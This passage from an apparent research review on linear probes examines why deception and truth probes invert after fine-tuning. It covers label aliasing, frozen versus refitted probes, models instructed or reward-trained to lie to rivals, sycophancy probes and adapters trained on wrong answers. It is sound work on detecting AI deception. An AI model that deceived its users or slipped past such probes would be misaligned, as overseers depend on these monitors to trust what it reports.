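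The scores of the constant-answer models fit this account, but Jayabahu did not test it directly. A direct test would compare the probe's scores with both the prescribed answer and the model's actual answer on trials where the model breaks the rules of the game. The models that inverted most strongly almost never broke the rules, so they provide few trials for this test.

How often a model lies does not predict the probe's score either. An instructed Mistral-7B lied to rivals every time, but its ally-fitted probe scored 0.970. This model told allies the truth on only 53% of trials, so it didn't reliably distinguish allies from rivals. In every recorded run where the model told allies the truth at least 98% of the time and lied to rivals at least 99% of the time, the final-layer probe scored 0.056 or lower. Some of these runs shared trials, and Jayabahu presents the pattern as an observed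 association.

### Refitted and frozen probes

A probe trained on the fine-tuned model has the same aliasing problem if its training data contains only honest or compliant examples, and fine-tuning may have made the problem better or worse.

In the worked example, suppose fine-tuning leaves truth at a strength of 1 and raises the answer from 0.5 to 2. A probe fitted on the base model's ally trials scores 0.83 on that model's rival trials. The same probe, frozen, scores 0.50 on the fine-tuned model's rival trials, and a probe refitted on the fine-tuned model's ally trials scores 0.03 on them. Fine-tuning has strengthened the answer but left the truth axis unchanged. Researchers therefore need to fit the fine-tuned model's own probe on the same kind of trial they will test it on.

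Jayabahu found a large difference between refitted and frozen probes even when the model's weights were identical. Llama-3.1-8B played a version of the game without the letter code, under 15 wordings of the instruction to deceive rivals. Jayabahu fitted one probe on ally trials under a reference wording and kept it frozen for the other 14. For comparison, Jayabahu also fitted a separate probe on each wording's ally trials.

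The refitted probes scored from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival trials. Taken alone, the low scores would suggest that some wordings reversed the model's representation of truth. The frozen probe scored from 0.875 to 1.000 and never inverted. For one wording, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe 0.986 on the same trials, although both had classified every held-out ally trial correctly. At most one of them can be a good guide to whether the truth was readable on those trials, and the ally data can't show which one, if either.

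Differences in behaviour did not explain the spread. Two wordings led the model to lie on 80.3% and 80.5% of rival trials, yet their refitted probes scored 0.998 and 0.080. Across all 12 pairs of wordings with similar rates of lying, the refitted scores differed by a median of 0.335. The frozen scores differed by a median of 0.025 in the ten pairs that could be compared.

The activations differed between wordings, so refitting does not explain all of the variation. From layer 16 onwards, all 14 wordings moved the activations further from the reference on rival trials than on ally trials. A refitted probe's score reflects both this change in the activations and the change in the probe's weights.

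A frozen probe can also give a misleading result. Jayabahu applied mixed probes from the original game to a version in which the model had to work out the bit, and one probe's score fell to 0.282 on the reward-trained Gemma model. Probes refitted on the new version reached 1.000 by layer 24. Reporting only the frozen score, or only the refitted one, would have led to the wrong conclusion in one of these two experiments.

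### A bit that the model has to work out

In the original game, the prompt states the bit outright. A probe that recovers it perfectly may just be reading a copy of the prompt the model carried forward, so its success doesn't show that the model has a belief about the answer. Jayabahu calls this the most important limitation of the positive result.

The second version of the game removes the stated value. Instead, the prompt gives two quantities, such as 74 items in one queue and 21 in another, and a rule for setting the bit by comparing them. Some rules set the bit to 1 if the first quantity is larger, and others if the first quantity is smaller. Neither the position of the larger number nor the direction of the rule predicts the bit on its own.

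For an instructed Gemma-2-9B, the mixed probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 by layer 24. Separate probes for the position of the larger number and the direction of the rule had already scored 1.000 at layers 8 and 16. Both were therefore linearly readable well before the bit itself, which is evidence against simple copying. A mixed probe trained on two of the four prompt templates scored AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.98 on the other two from layer 28 onwards.

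Limiting the training data to one direction of the rule created a new alias. If the bit is always 1 when the first quantity is larger, then "the bit is 1" and "the first quantity is larger" are the same label. A probe trained on these prompts scored 1.000 on new prompts with the same rule. On prompts with the rule reversed, it scored 0.000 at layers 16 and 20 and 0.939 at layer 28. The alias caused the complete inversion at layers 16 and 20, with no change in the model's weights.

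This version does not reproduce the main result. Three attempts to use rewards to train a model to deceive only rivals failed. The instructed Gemma and Qwen models lied on only 54.5% and 63.9% of rival trials and answered 73.3% and 86.3% of compliant trials correctly. Their ally-fitted probes fell below chance at some layers, to 0.374 and 0.285, but stayed far above 0.006.

### Steering with the two directions

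The mixed probe was the better probe for truth, but its direction had less influence on the model's answers than the ally-fitted probe's. Jayabahu added varying amounts of each direction to the instructed Gemma model's activations at layer 32 and measured how often the model answered rivals truthfully when the true bit was 1. The share of truthful answers ranged from 37% to 52% with the mixed direction and from 16% to 93% with the ally-fitted direction.

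In the reward-trained Gemma model, the mixed direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful, even when the added vector was 1.35 times as long as a typical activation. But in the reward-trained Qwen model, a vector more than twice the typical length raised the share of truthful answers to 57% when the true bit was 1.

We would expect roughly this result if the ally-fitted direction contained a large answer component, but the experiment can't establish that it did. Each push had the same sign on every trial, so it could have made the model favour the answer 1 regardless of the truth. In the instructed Gemma model, almost none of the pushes produced truthful answers when the true bit was 0. An attempt to delete the bit was also inconclusive, because new probes could still recover it afterwards.

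### How far aliasing explains other inversions

Jayabahu does not claim that aliasing caused the inversions found in other studies. One is the AUROC of 0.374 that Natarajan and colleagues reported for prompted deception. Another is the average AUROC of 0.376 that Taufeeque and colleagues (2026) found across four models after reinforcement learning, when they tested deception probes outside the domain of that training. The standard deviation was 0.261, so the average does not show that every model inverted. Taufeeque and colleagues also present evidence that the representations drifted during training, which the labelling argument does not refute.

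The labels in those studies are different too. Many deception probes learn to tell whether the prompt asked for honesty or deception. If half the trials use each instruction, the share on which "the prompt asked for deception" agrees with "the model lied" is

agreement = ½[(1 − h) + d],

where h is the rate of lying under the honest instruction and d is the rate under the deceptive one. A model that never lies under the first and always lies under the second gives an agreement of 1, which is perfect aliasing. One Llama model in the game lied on 11.8% and 68.8% of the relevant trials, so the agreement was 0.785. With an agreement of 0.95, a researcher would need about 500 trials to collect 25 on which the labels differ. With an agreement of 1, no number would be enough.

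Natarajan and colleagues inserted the same factual statement under both instructions, so whether the statement is false is unrelated to the training label, and the two agree exactly half the time. Their probe may have an alias, but it can't be the one in Jayabahu's game. To show that aliasing caused a particular inversion, a researcher would have to name the competing label, show that it agreed with the intended one in the training data, and find test examples where the two differ.

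Mixed fitting requires correctly labeled examples of deception, which a developer may not have if nobody has yet caught the model lying. The developer could produce some by instructing the model to lie, but a probe trained on them might fail on deception that the model had learned through reward. Jayabahu's results don't show how to identify a truth probe from compliant examples alone.

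## Separating a changed representation from a changed readout

Suppose an inversion has survived the checks on sampling and data splits, and no alias in the training labels explains it. Fine-tuning may then have changed any of four things:

- The concept direction. The two classes now differ along another direction, while most other concepts stay where they were.
- The concept's relation to other concepts. In the base model, giving in to a user may have resembled stating a falsehood, for example, and in the fine-tuned model it may not.
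- The coordinates. All the activations have rotated or stretched together, which misdirects every old probe but doesn't alter what the network computes.
- The readout. The model represents the input as before but turns it into an answer differently.

The score alone can't distinguish these four possibilities. For example, Taufeeque and colleagues report a mean off-domain AUROC of 0.376 after reinforcement learning not aimed at the probe, which is compatible with all four. Showing that the two models' activations have the same overall shape doesn't help either. *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* (2026) points out that a transferred probe can still fail if the direction that solves the task has shifted.

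### Tests for each pair of explanations

| Explanations | Test | How to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| Direction or coordinates | Transfer probes for several unrelated concepts too. | A changed direction affects mainly this concept's probe. Changed coordinates affect most of the probes. |
| Direction or readout | Apply the old probe at the input's own positions, before the question and answer cue. | A changed direction inverts the probe there. A changed readout affects it only near the answer. |
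| Direction or relation | Apply the old probes for both concepts, each to its own labelled data. | A probe fails if its concept moved. If both still work but fresh probes no longer transfer between the concepts, only the relation changed. |
| Relation or coordinates | In each model, fit a fresh probe on one concept and test it on the other. | A changed relation alters the score. Changed coordinates leave it the same. |
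| Relation or readout | Make the same comparison at the input's own positions. | A changed relation appears there. A changed readout appears only near the answer. |
| Coordinates or readout | Feed the fine-tuned model's lower-layer activations into the base model's upper layers. | Changed coordinates make the output break down. With a changed readout alone, it stays fluent. |

The fourth test works because an affine change of coordinates cancels out when both probes adjust to it. If x′ = Ax + c, a probe u that keeps its scores becomes u′ = (A⁻¹)ᵀu, and the covariance Σ becomes Σ′ = AΣAᵀ. For two probes u and v, this gives

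u′ᵀΣ′v′ = uᵀA⁻¹AΣAᵀ(A⁻¹)ᵀv = uᵀΣv.

The covariance-weighted cosine between the probes therefore stays the same. If u = (1, 0), v = (0.6, 0.8), and both units have a variance of 1, the ordinary and weighted cosines are both 0.6. Stretching the second unit tenfold changes v to (0.6, 0.08) and raises the ordinary cosine to 0.99, but the weighted cosine is still 0.6. The weighted cosine stays only approximately the same for probes fitted with a penalty on large weights.

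A linear map fitted between the two models without concept labels can repair a probe, but this is weaker evidence about why the probe failed. Reversing a single direction is also a linear map, so if the prompts used for fitting vary in the concept, the map can undo a real reversal and make it look like a change of coordinates. Probes for unrelated concepts can help distinguish the two, because a general change of coordinates should have made them less accurate too.

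The clearest sign of a changed representation would be a base-model probe whose predictions reverse on the fine-tuned model, given identical prompts and read at positions before the answer, while probes for unrelated concepts keep working. The probe's training data would need to separate the concept from others likely to correlate with it. The evidence would be stronger if copying the fine-tuned model's activations into the base model also changed the base model's answers, because the change would affect something the model uses.

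### The wrapper view

The idea that fine-tuning mostly leaves representations alone predates these tests. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024) argued that fine-tuning usually adds a "wrapper", a small transformation on top of abilities the model already has. They worked mainly with small transformers trained on artificial tasks, so they knew what each model had learned.

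In one experiment, a model learned to count the letter "a" in a string and was then fine-tuned to count "b". In some versions of the fine-tuning data, every string had one more "b" than "a", so the model could get the right answer by counting the "a"s and adding one.

Models that had rarely counted "b" before fine-tuning relied on this shortcut. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, a linear probe could still recover the number of "a"s, and removing 5 to 15 neurons largely restored the model's original ability. When retrained on the original task, the model also relearned it faster than a model pretrained to count "b" learned it.

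Jain and colleagues found something similar in models that wrote short children's stories. They fine-tuned the models to stop using plot twists, then trained them to use twists again. In one model, 30 steps of retraining raised the share of stories with a twist from 44% to 81%. The same training raised it from 12% to only 31% in a model that had never seen twists in pretraining.

The main exception came when fine-tuning used a higher learning rate and the old ability was only loosely related to the new task. Probes then recovered that ability less well. The wrapper view therefore depends on how much fine-tuning changed the weights. Most of the evidence also came from models far smaller than current ones.

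### Probes at the text and at the answer

If fine-tuning only adds a wrapper, a probe trained on the base model should still work where the fine-tuned model processes the input and fail mainly where that model forms the answer. Laubrock tested this with six open base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters and their post-trained versions.

The models judged whether a German text came from a person or an AI. The texts were 300 chat messages cut to 25 words, 103 newspaper segments and 238 textbook summaries. Laubrock scored each answer by the difference in log-probability between "KI" (AI) and "Mensch" (human), averaged over both orders of the options. The main comparison used the same plain prompt for both versions of a model.

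Probes two-thirds of the way through the network separated the two kinds of text well, with a median d′ of 1.35 for chats, 2.66 for newspaper segments and 3.70 for summaries. The models' own answers separated them far less well. Post-training lowered the answers' d′ by 0.34 on average (95% interval 0.11 to 0.56), and some answers ranked the texts in reverse. For example, the post-trained Qwen3-8B's answers had a d′ of −1.01 on the newspaper segments, equivalent to an AUROC of 0.24.

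To compare the representations, Laubrock trained probes at every layer of each version and tested them on the other. Laubrock standardised each version's activations with that version's own means and standard deviations, which removes shifts and rescaling of individual units. The transfer loss is the drop in d′ compared with a probe trained and tested on the same version.

At the text's own positions, the average loss in d′ was at most 0.15 at any depth. At the last position of the prompt, just before the answer, the average loss grew with depth and reached 0.7 to 1.9 in the top third of the network. For a probe that starts with a d′ of 2 (an AUROC of 0.92), a loss of 0.15 lowers the AUROC to 0.90, a loss of 0.7 lowers it to 0.82, and a loss of 1.9 lowers it to 0.53.

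There were exceptions at both places. In the top layers of OLMo 2, text-position probes lost up to 0.54 in d′ on the textbook summaries. Many other text-position probes were at the highest d′ that the number of texts allowed, which could hide a loss. The chats are the fairest test because their probes were below that ceiling, and the largest loss there was 0.16. In Gemma 3, a general measure of similarity showed that the text activations had changed noticeably, even though the probes still transferred.

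At the last position, OLMo 2's probe for the truth of negated statements did no worse in the upper layers after post-training. But in four of the six model families, even fresh probes did worse on at least one set of texts at this position after post-training, by as much as 0.90. Post-training therefore made some of the information there harder to read, as well as moving it.

### Reversing the answers with new training data

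Laubrock also deliberately produced an inverted readout by fine-tuning the OLMo 2 base model with low-rank adapters on 20,000 ordinary conversations and about 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of news texts. The fine-tuned model's answers had a d′ of 2.18 on the newspaper segments but −0.58 on the chats.

The representation of the chats had hardly changed. A fresh probe at the last position had a d′ of 1.32 on them, versus 1.42 in the base model, and probes at the text positions transferred between the two models with almost no loss. A researcher who looked only at the answers could have concluded that the model had reversed its representation of authorship.

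The reversal originated in the texts, because features that marked AI writing in the news tended to mark human writing in the chats. On the chats, a news probe from the base model had a d′ of −0.44, and a classifier that used only word frequencies had a d′ of −0.53. The fine-tuned model's answers to individual chats also had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the base model's news probe, compared with 0.04 after training with random labels.

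Training can considerably rearrange the representation at the last position, and so produce a large transfer loss, without making the answers more or less accurate. On the newspaper segments, the loss in the top third of the network was 0.22 after training on conversations alone, 0.86 after adding randomly labelled judgments and 2.09 after adding correctly labelled ones. Yet with random labels, the answers were no more or less accurate than after training on conversations alone.

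### Exchanging activations between checkpoints

Probes show only what a classifier can read, so Laubrock also copied activations from one checkpoint into another during a run. In Apertus, a Swiss open model, supervised fine-tuning had lowered the d′ of the model's answers on the textbook summaries from 0.43 to −0.04. Copying the base model's activations for the text into the fine-tuned model halfway through the network left d′ at −0.11. Copying the activations for the question and answer cue at the same depth raised it to 0.41. OLMo 2 showed the same pattern at that depth.

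Lower in the network, copying the text activations from the fine-tuned model into the base model transferred between 22% and 46% of the change in Apertus, but none in OLMo 2. The result halfway through the network therefore doesn't mean that fine-tuning left the text's representation unchanged at every layer.

A changed readout can also be in layers before the final ones. Laubrock built hybrids that joined the lower layers of one checkpoint to the upper layers of the other. Putting the first 8 of 32 fine-tuned layers under the base model's upper layers brought Apertus down to −0.50. This is worse than either original model, so combining the layers had effects of its own. The result shows which weights can produce the change, but not where the model computes it. All the hybrids still produced fluent text, which is good evidence that fine-tuning had not changed the coordinates much.

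Negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", gave a clearer case of a changed representation. Probes at the last position could perfectly separate true statements from false ones in every base model. But the base models' own answers had a d′ of only −0.88 for Apertus and 0.80 for OLMo 2. Supervised fine-tuning raised d′ to 4.54 for Apertus, the maximum for this test, and to 3.36 for OLMo 2.

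Fine-tuning also changed how negated statements related to plain ones. Laubrock trained a probe on plain statements in each checkpoint and tested it on negated statements in the same checkpoint:

| Model | Base d′ | Base AUROC | Fine-tuned d′ | Fine-tuned AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | −1.28 | 0.18 | +0.69 | 0.69 |
| Apertus | −1.43 | 0.16 | +3.05 | 0.98 |

Here the base models had the inversion and fine-tuning removed it. A change of coordinates probably doesn't explain this, since no probe was trained on one checkpoint and tested on another. But the probes read the last position, so we can't tell from the scores whether the statement's representation changed or only how the model formed its answer.

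Copying activations separated these possibilities. In OLMo 2, copying only the statement's layer 12 activations from the fine-tuned model into the base model produced 82% of the improvement in its answers. The later layers and the activations at all other positions were still the base model's. Fine-tuning had therefore changed the statement's representation in a way that the base model's later layers could already use. The figure was still 75% when the statement came before the question, so the change did not depend on the model having already processed the question.

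In the other three models tested, the statement's activations carried at most 19% to 45% of the improvement into the base model. In all four models, most or all of the change was at the positions after the statement by the middle of the network.

The wrapper view fits some of this evidence, because fine-tuning often changed the answers much more than it changed what probes could read from the text. But Jain and colleagues located wrappers in the second half of their models, while in Apertus the first quarter of the layers could carry the change. OLMo 2's new representation of negated statements doesn't fit the wrapper view at all.

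### Truth and sycophancy before and after post-training

Ying and colleagues provide the strongest evidence from probes alone that post-training moved a concept's representation. Their results depend on how they labelled each dataset, because "true" and "honest" sometimes mean different things.

The label was literal truth for four kinds of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logical claims and facts about fiction. Gemini-3-Pro wrote about 1,200 statements of each kind, half of them false, and the researchers presented each one as the model's reply to "Please tell me a fact." In a separate ethics dataset, the label was whether the model's verdict on an action was right.

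The sycophancy labels came from a model's own answers. The researchers asked the model a science question, then asked it again after adding the biography of an invented expert and the answer that the expert preferred. The second answer counted as a lie if the model changed its original answer to match the expert's, and as honest if the expert preferred the model's original answer and the model kept it. The model agreed with the expert in both classes, so a probe couldn't separate them by detecting agreement.

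The last dataset, expectation-inverted lying, used the instruction "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world." Since the user expected falsehoods, the researchers counted true statements as lies. The probe trained on these labels scored about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements.

Much of this inversion follows from how the training statements were labelled. A probe that detected only literal truth would learn to score true statements as lies, so its AUROC on ordinary statements would be near 0. A probe that detected only whether a statement met the user's expectations would have an AUROC near 1. The actual AUROC of 0.28 is closer to that of the literal-truth probe. Labelling the same training statements by literal truth would have reversed the probe's sign and given an AUROC of 0.72. All the activations came from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, so this inversion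 is not evidence about the effects of fine-tuning.

Truth probes tested on sycophancy did worse in the Llama chat models than in their base versions. AUROC fell from 0.74 to 0.62 in the 70-billion-parameter model and from 0.74 to 0.59 in the 8-billion-parameter model. Measured as d′, the separation fell by more than half. A smaller Llama pair showed a similar decline. Two Qwen pairs did too, but only with a stronger penalty on large weights.

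Each probe was trained and tested on the same model, so a change of coordinates is again an unlikely explanation. The relation between sycophancy and literal truth was weaker after post-training, but it was not reversed, because the scores remained above chance.

Two features of the design make it hard to say what caused the change. First, the probes averaged activations over the model's response, when it was already giving its answer, so they may have detected a change in how the model forms answers rather than in how it represents sycophancy. Second, the paper doesn't specify whether the base models' sycophancy labels came from their own answers or from the chat models'. If each model's labels came from its own answers, the two versions may have given in on different questions. If all the labels came from the chat models, the base models were tested with labels that described another model's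 behaviour. Repeating the comparison on questions where both models gave in would remove this labelling problem.

The representations of the two concepts also still overlapped in the chat models. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a probe trained on all the datasets together did about as well on each dataset as the best probe trained on a single one. A shared direction can therefore exist even when probes transfer poorly from one dataset to another.

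Ying and colleagues extracted five mutually orthogonal directions, all of which separated the classes well across datasets. Two accurate probes can therefore be orthogonal within a single model. A large angle between a base model's probe and a chat model's probe may mean only that fitting picked out a different direction in each model, even though both directions exist in both models.

### Rebuilding a probe from a few activations

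Leask and Al Moubayed, in work from the MATS research programme, developed a method that makes probe transfer less dependent on coordinates. They write a probe's direction as a weighted sum of as few as ten of the model's activations, without losing task performance.

Suppose a probe's direction is a weighted sum of the activations for ten sentences, with weights that add up to zero, and fine-tuning applies the same rotation and shift to all activations. A researcher can rebuild the probe by running the same ten sentences through the fine-tuned model and combining the new activations with the old weights. The shift cancels, leaving the original direction, correctly rotated. The rebuilt probe ranks every input as before, while the original probe, with its direction unchanged, might fail completely.

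Leask and Al Moubayed report that their probes are unaffected by any affine change, including uneven stretches and rotations. They conclude that in some cases, such simple transformations are partly responsible for poor transfer from base to fine-tuned models, and that the structure of the representations changes less than other methods suggest. This is a reason to test for changed coordinates before claiming that a concept moved, but it doesn't mean that changed coordinates explain most transfer failures.

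### The mark left by low-rank fine-tuning

Some studies look for the effect of fine-tuning more directly by training a probe to tell two fine-tuned models apart. Zolfaghari (2026) shows in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* why the probe's success may have little to do with the concept of interest.

The study used low-rank adapters to fine-tune two versions of each of five models (1.4 to 9 billion parameters), an "honest" one on correct answers and a "dishonest" one on plausible wrong answers. Probes distinguished the two versions' activations with an AUROC of at least 0.9997, while the same procedure gave only 0.72 to 0.84 on the original models. A probe trained on one set of questions also worked on another, with AUROCs above 0.99 in four of the five models.

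A control experiment weakens these results as evidence that fine-tuning created a representation of dishonesty. Zolfaghari trained two more adapters for each model on random subsets of data unrelated to honesty. A probe could tell those apart too, with an AUROC between 0.99 and 1.00 from the first layer on.

Any two training runs produce slightly different weights, and a probe can easily detect even a small shift in the activations if the shift is similar for every prompt. It would also carry over to new questions, so good transfer doesn't show that the probe detects honesty. The problem is much smaller when a probe learns a concept within one model, because both classes share the same weights and a constant shift doesn't affect the AUROC.

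Zolfaghari found little overlap between the honesty direction and the direction that separated the control adapters, with average cosines below 0.05. This doesn't rule out the confound, because the honest and dishonest adapters also came from two separate training runs, and the difference between those runs could lie in a direction unrelated to the control pair's. Removing the control direction also made the honesty probe's predictions somewhat worse, increasing its log-loss by 4% to 23%.

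The honesty probe's AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59 when Zolfaghari reworded the questions. This suggests that the probe depended heavily on wording, though the adapters in that test may have had different settings from those in the main experiment.

A better design would train several honest and several dishonest adapters, using different random seeds and questions, and test the probe on adapters left out of its training data. The probe should then score near chance on average if it detects only traces of particular training runs, but should still work if it detects something common to dishonest training.

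## Measuring how widely an encoding is spread

To show that fine-tuning spread a concept over more units, researchers need to measure the concept's spread in the base and fine-tuned models and compare it with the spread of an arbitrary direction. Each of the three common measures can make an encoding look wider or narrower than it is.

### Sparse probes

A sparse probe is a linear probe that may use only k coordinates of the activation. The researcher picks the k most useful coordinates, fits a probe on them, and repeats this with larger k until the score stops improving. The k at which the score levels off is not necessarily the size of the encoding.

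That can be badly wrong when the classes are far apart. Suppose all 4,096 units carry a concept equally strongly and have independent noise. A probe on any k of them then has a class separation of d′ × √(k/4,096), where d′ is the separation for all the units together. This gives the following AUROCs:

| Units used | Full d′ of 2.33 | Full d′ of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
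| 1,000 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| 4,096 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

In the right-hand column, a probe on 100 units scores almost perfectly, though those units hold only 2.4% of the encoding. Any other 100 units would do equally well, so fitting probes on random sets of the same size can reveal the problem. The grammaticality study described earlier made this comparison, and probes on its random sets also had some success.

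### The participation ratio

The participation ratio measures how evenly the coordinates of a vector w share its squared length. The vector can be a probe's weights or a concept direction:

PR = (Σw²)² / Σw⁴

A vector with one nonzero coordinate has a ratio of 1, and a vector with n equal nonzero coordinates and zeros elsewhere has a ratio of n. The largest coordinates count most because of the fourth powers. For example, w = (3, 1, 1, 1) has a ratio of 144/84, or about 1.7, even though all four coordinates are nonzero.

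A random direction in 4,096 dimensions has a participation ratio of about 1,365, a third of the number of dimensions. About 95% of random directions fall between 1,300 and 1,430. We should therefore expect a "fully distributed" encoding by default, and only a ratio well outside this range needs an explanation. The largest 10% of a random direction's coordinates (about 410) hold 44% of its squared length, so finding that 410 units carry nearly half of a concept is not evidence that the concept is localized.

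Noise in the weights also moves the ratio towards the random value. Suppose one unit encodes the whole concept, with an AUROC of 0.95 on its own, and the other 4,095 contain only independent noise with the same variance. A difference-of-means probe fitted on 200 examples per class has a participation ratio of about 70, because small errors in thousands of coordinates add up. With 2,000 examples per class, the ratio is about 3.

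A concept can therefore seem to spread out just because it became weaker. If fine-tuning halved the class separation on that single unit, the ratio with 200 examples per class would rise from about 70 to about 580. Using the same number of labels for both models doesn't solve this, so the researcher should also recompute the ratio with more labels and check whether it is still falling.

### Counting directions

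The third measure counts directions instead of units. The researcher fits a probe, removes the component of the activations along its weight vector, and repeats this on what is left until a new probe scores at chance. If a concept lies on a single direction, the count should be one, even if that direction involves every unit.

The count depends on how the researcher finds each direction. In the earlier example, two units had within-class variances of 100 and 1 and a class difference of (10, 2). Removing the direction of the class difference makes the two class means equal. If the classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, no linear probe can then beat chance, so the count is one. The best linear probe, however, has weights of (0.1, 2). After the researcher removes that direction instead, a new probe still reaches 0.76, so the count is two. In a real model with thousands of correlated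 units, the two counts could differ much more.

Properties that correlate with the concept can also raise the count of directions. If Bürger and colleagues had kept removing directions after their first two, they would probably have counted topic-specific features as part of the encoding of truth.

### The choice of coordinates and penalty

The results of sparse probes and the participation ratio depend on the choice of coordinates. For example, if a concept lies on the first of two units, its direction is (1, 0) and its participation ratio is 1. After a 45° rotation of the activations, the direction is (0.71, 0.71) and the ratio is 2. In 4,096 dimensions, a suitable rotation can produce any ratio from 1 to 4,096 without changing what a linear probe can read.

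This matters most for the residual stream, because in some transformers it can be rotated without changing the outputs if the weights are adjusted to match. MLP neurons are more plausible as natural units, because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately. A base model and its fine-tuned version usually share most of their coordinates, so comparing their ratios can still be meaningful. A researcher can check whether the units matter by applying the same random rotation to both sets of activations and refitting the sparse probes. If the curves don't change, the original units were no better than arbitrary directions.

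The ratio also depends on whether the researcher measures the probe's weights or the concept direction, and on whether they standardize the units first. In the two-unit example, the best probe's weights of (0.1, 2) have a ratio of 1.01, with nearly all the weight on the second unit. The concept direction (10, 2) has a ratio of 1.08, with nearly all of its length on the first unit. By either ratio, the encoding looks localized, but in different units. If the researcher standardizes the units first, the probe's weights become (1, 2), with a ratio of 1.47.

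The ratio also depends on the penalty used to fit the probe. Suppose ten units are exact copies of each other and the probe must put a total weight of 1 on them. An L2 penalty adds up the squared weights, so it is 1 if the probe uses a single unit but only 0.1 if it gives each unit a weight of 0.1. The fitted probe therefore uses all ten equally and has a ratio of 10. An L1 penalty adds up the absolute weights, so it is 1 in both cases. But if one unit's signal is 1% larger than the others', using that unit alone lowers the penalty to about 0.99, so the fitted probe uses only that unit and has a ratio of 1.

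Logistic regression with the usual L2 penalty tends to spread a probe's weights over correlated units, while an L1 penalty tends to concentrate them on a few. If fine-tuning makes units more correlated, the L2 ratio could rise even though every unit that carried the concept still carries it. A result is more convincing if it holds with both penalties.

### Concepts with known labels

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested sparse probes for four concepts, which were voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They used a grammar to generate about 380,000 sentences, controlling all four concepts in each, and ran them through two small language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

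The researchers compared two sets of coordinates. One was the units of the residual stream, which the paper calls neurons. The other came from sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rewrite each activation as a weighted sum of a few vectors, called features, from a long list called a dictionary.

With most types of dictionary, sparse probes levelled off at around ten features and recovered most of the performance of a probe on the whole activation. Probes on the residual-stream units needed more coordinates, and probes on the simplest type of dictionary, the ReLU autoencoder, were still improving at 50 features. The number of coordinates a concept seemed to occupy therefore depended on the basis, even though the activations came from the same models.

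The method of choosing coordinates also affected the curve. Picking those with the largest weights in an L1-penalised probe worked better for very small k, but picking those with the largest difference between class means generally worked better once k passed a point somewhere between five and ten.

Mueller and colleagues also found that most features were specific to one concept, but most concepts involved several features. Steering with a concept's top feature often changed other concepts too, so even the specific features did not control concepts independently.

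The study also shows how mutually exclusive labels produce an inversion without fine-tuning. A probe for one value of a concept, such as positive sentiment, predicted another value, such as negative sentiment, with below-chance accuracy. If a concept has c equally common values, and a perfect probe for one value doesn't distinguish among the others, its AUROC on the label for another value is

AUROC = (c − 2) / (2(c − 1)).

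This gives 0 for the two tenses, 0.25 for the three sentiments and 0.33 for the four subject areas. A probe for positive sentiment transferred to a dataset labelled for negative sentiment would get an AUROC of 0.25 even if the representation had not changed.

### Probes on random features

A probe can also succeed on a network that has learned nothing, as it did on the randomly weighted BERT. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) explain in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* that a large set of random nonlinear functions of an input is usually varied enough for a weighted sum of them to approximate almost any smooth property of that input.

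The researchers showed this in a simulation. They expanded two hidden quantities into 256 fixed nonlinear functions and passed the results through a small network. Once the network was about 100 units wide, a linear probe recovered both quantities almost perfectly, even when the network's weights were random.

They then used the hidden quantities to predict the activations, the reverse of probing, and measured the share of the activations' variance that this explained. With 1,024 units, the share was about 0.2 for the random network, 0.78 for a trained network, and 0.99 for one trained with a penalty on large weights. The two trained networks were equally easy to probe, so the probe's score did not show this difference.

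The two measures can differ even more for a single concept. If activations vary equally in 4,096 directions and a concept has an AUROC of 0.95 along one of them, the concept explains only about 0.03% of the total variance.

Real models fell between the extremes. Kutluozen and colleagues gave DINOv3, a vision model, drawings with four people and two animals, and fitted probes for their positions. On average, the probes explained 88% of the variance in the positions. The positions explained only 18% of the variance in the activations, compared with 2% in the same network with random weights.

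The trained model also concentrated this information in fewer directions. It needed only its 17 leading principal components (the directions in which activations vary most) to capture 90% of the variance that the positions could predict, while the random networks needed 55 to 59. Rotating the activations wouldn't change these counts, so they avoid the main fault of unit-based measures, but the researchers have not yet applied the counts to language models.

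The paper also reports a participation ratio, but one calculated from the eigenvalues of the activations' covariance matrix (the variances along the principal components) instead of the squared weights. This ratio measures how many dimensions the activations as a whole vary in, not how many units carry a particular concept. A rise in one ratio after fine-tuning therefore doesn't imply a rise in the other.

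### Facts in the neuron basis

Two posts from the Anthropic Fellows Program argue that single neurons are easier to interpret than they seemed to researchers, who have often turned to dictionaries instead. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines both what activates a neuron and what it contributes to the model's output. An MLP neuron always adds the same vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation, so its contribution can be easier to describe than the inputs that activate it.

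One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, promotes the token "John" both when the answer is the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs have little in common, and the name doesn't appear in an automated description of what activates the neuron.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Facts were still distributed, since making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. Shone and Dunlap conclude that facts are distributed but still readable. If they are right, a high participation ratio doesn't mean an encoding is uninterpretable, because a researcher may be able to describe what each of its many neurons contributes.

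Arora and colleagues also found that MLP neurons were as sparse a basis as sparse-autoencoder features. The sparse probes of Mueller and colleagues needed more neurons than dictionary features, but the two results need not conflict. Mueller and colleagues' "neurons" were coordinates of the residual stream, and the study measured how many were needed to predict a label. Arora and colleagues instead traced which MLP neurons affected an output.

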